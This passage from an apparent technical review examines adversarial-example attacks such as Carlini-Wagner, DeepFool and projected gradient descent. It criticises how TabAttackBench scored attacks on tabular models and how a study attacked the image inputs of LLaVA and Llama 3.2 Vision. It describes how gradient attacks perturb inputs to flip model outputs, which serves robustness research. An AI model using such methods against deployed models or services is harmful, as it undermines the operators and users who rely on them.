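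A white-box attacker can repair such failures privately with Carlini and Wagner's greedy search, but a black-box attacker has to query the target for each attempt. Comparing the attacks after rounding, with the repair queries counted, would better show what each can do against a service that accepts ordinary image files.

### Data in tables

Much of the data organisations use comes in tables, where a small L2 distance may not mean a small change, or even a possible one. A bank's table of loan applicants might have a numerical column for income and a categorical one for marital status. Categories are commonly converted for a model by one-hot encoding, which makes a separate column for each possible answer and puts a 1 in the correct column and a 0 in the others. Changing "married" to "single" then alters two columns by 1 each, for an L2 distance of 1.41. Changing "married" from 1 to 0.9 is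 an L2 distance of only 0.1, but no real applicant could have that value, because the column can only hold 0 or 1.

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) tested Carlini-Wagner and four other white-box attacks on 11 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they attacked a logistic regression model, a small neural network and two transformers. They chose white-box attacks partly because these give an "upper-bound evaluation of vulnerability".

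Carlini-Wagner generally had the lowest L2 distances. On Adult, a set of census records, its averages ranged from 0.00 to 0.13 depending on the model, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for DeepFool and mostly 0.64 to 1.96 for the three attacks designed for L∞. But its success rate varied widely. It reached nearly 100% on three of the four models for an electricity dataset, but barely beat random noise on some purely numerical datasets. It also left categorical columns almost unchanged.

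He and colleagues report a distance of zero for Carlini-Wagner against logistic regression on the phoneme dataset, which they describe as "exceptional proximity". The distance is zero because the attack changed 0% of the features. They apparently count failed attacks as changes of size zero, which lowers the average distance even more than leaving them out would.

The benchmark's success rates also include errors the attack did not cause, because its formula counts every input that ends up with a wrong label. The phoneme model was only 71% accurate before any attack, so an attack that changed nothing would have a 29% success rate.

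The settings probably explain part of Carlini-Wagner's poor performance. He et al. tried ten values of $c$ with only ten optimisation steps each, while the original program allows up to 10,000 steps per value. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a full run would do on tabular data. But this version of Carlini-Wagner did not give an upper bound on vulnerability, since the L∞ attacks succeeded more often on most of the datasets.

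A low L2 distance didn't guarantee plausible data either. On a breast-cancer dataset, 67% to 93% of the adversarial examples from Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool were statistical outliers. He et al. suggest trying other distances for mixed data, such as Gower's, which handles both numerical and categorical columns.

### Image-and-text models, and text

A model that answers questions about pictures also accepts continuous pixel values, so gradient attacks work on its image input. But it outputs text instead of one label from a fixed list, so there is no single boundary for a minimum-distortion attack to find. The evaluator first has to decide which answers count as wrong.

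Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested two such models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions about photographs. They describe Carlini-Wagner as generally more powerful than the fast gradient sign method, but they didn't run it. Their only attack was projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit, and they list Carlini-Wagner under future work. These are some of the results, as the share of questions answered correctly:

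| L∞ limit | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

(Llama's accuracy without an attack was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, which Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up.)

These results are a weak guide to the best possible attack. Llama answered more questions correctly at a limit of 16/255 than at 8/255, although the higher limit allows every change that the lower one does. That difference is small enough to be chance, but chance is a harder explanation to accept for the last row, where LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly at 255/255, a limit that let the attacker replace the picture entirely. LLaVA may have guessed some answers from the question alone, or the attack may have been too weak. The results also don't include L2 distortions to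 compare with those of a black-box attack.

Gradient search is weaker on text because text consists of discrete symbols, so a gradient attack gives a poor upper bound on what other text attacks might achieve. Fox and colleagues cite 2023 research in which attacks on text often failed because the methods were weak, not because the models were robust, while attacks that made small changes to images still worked.
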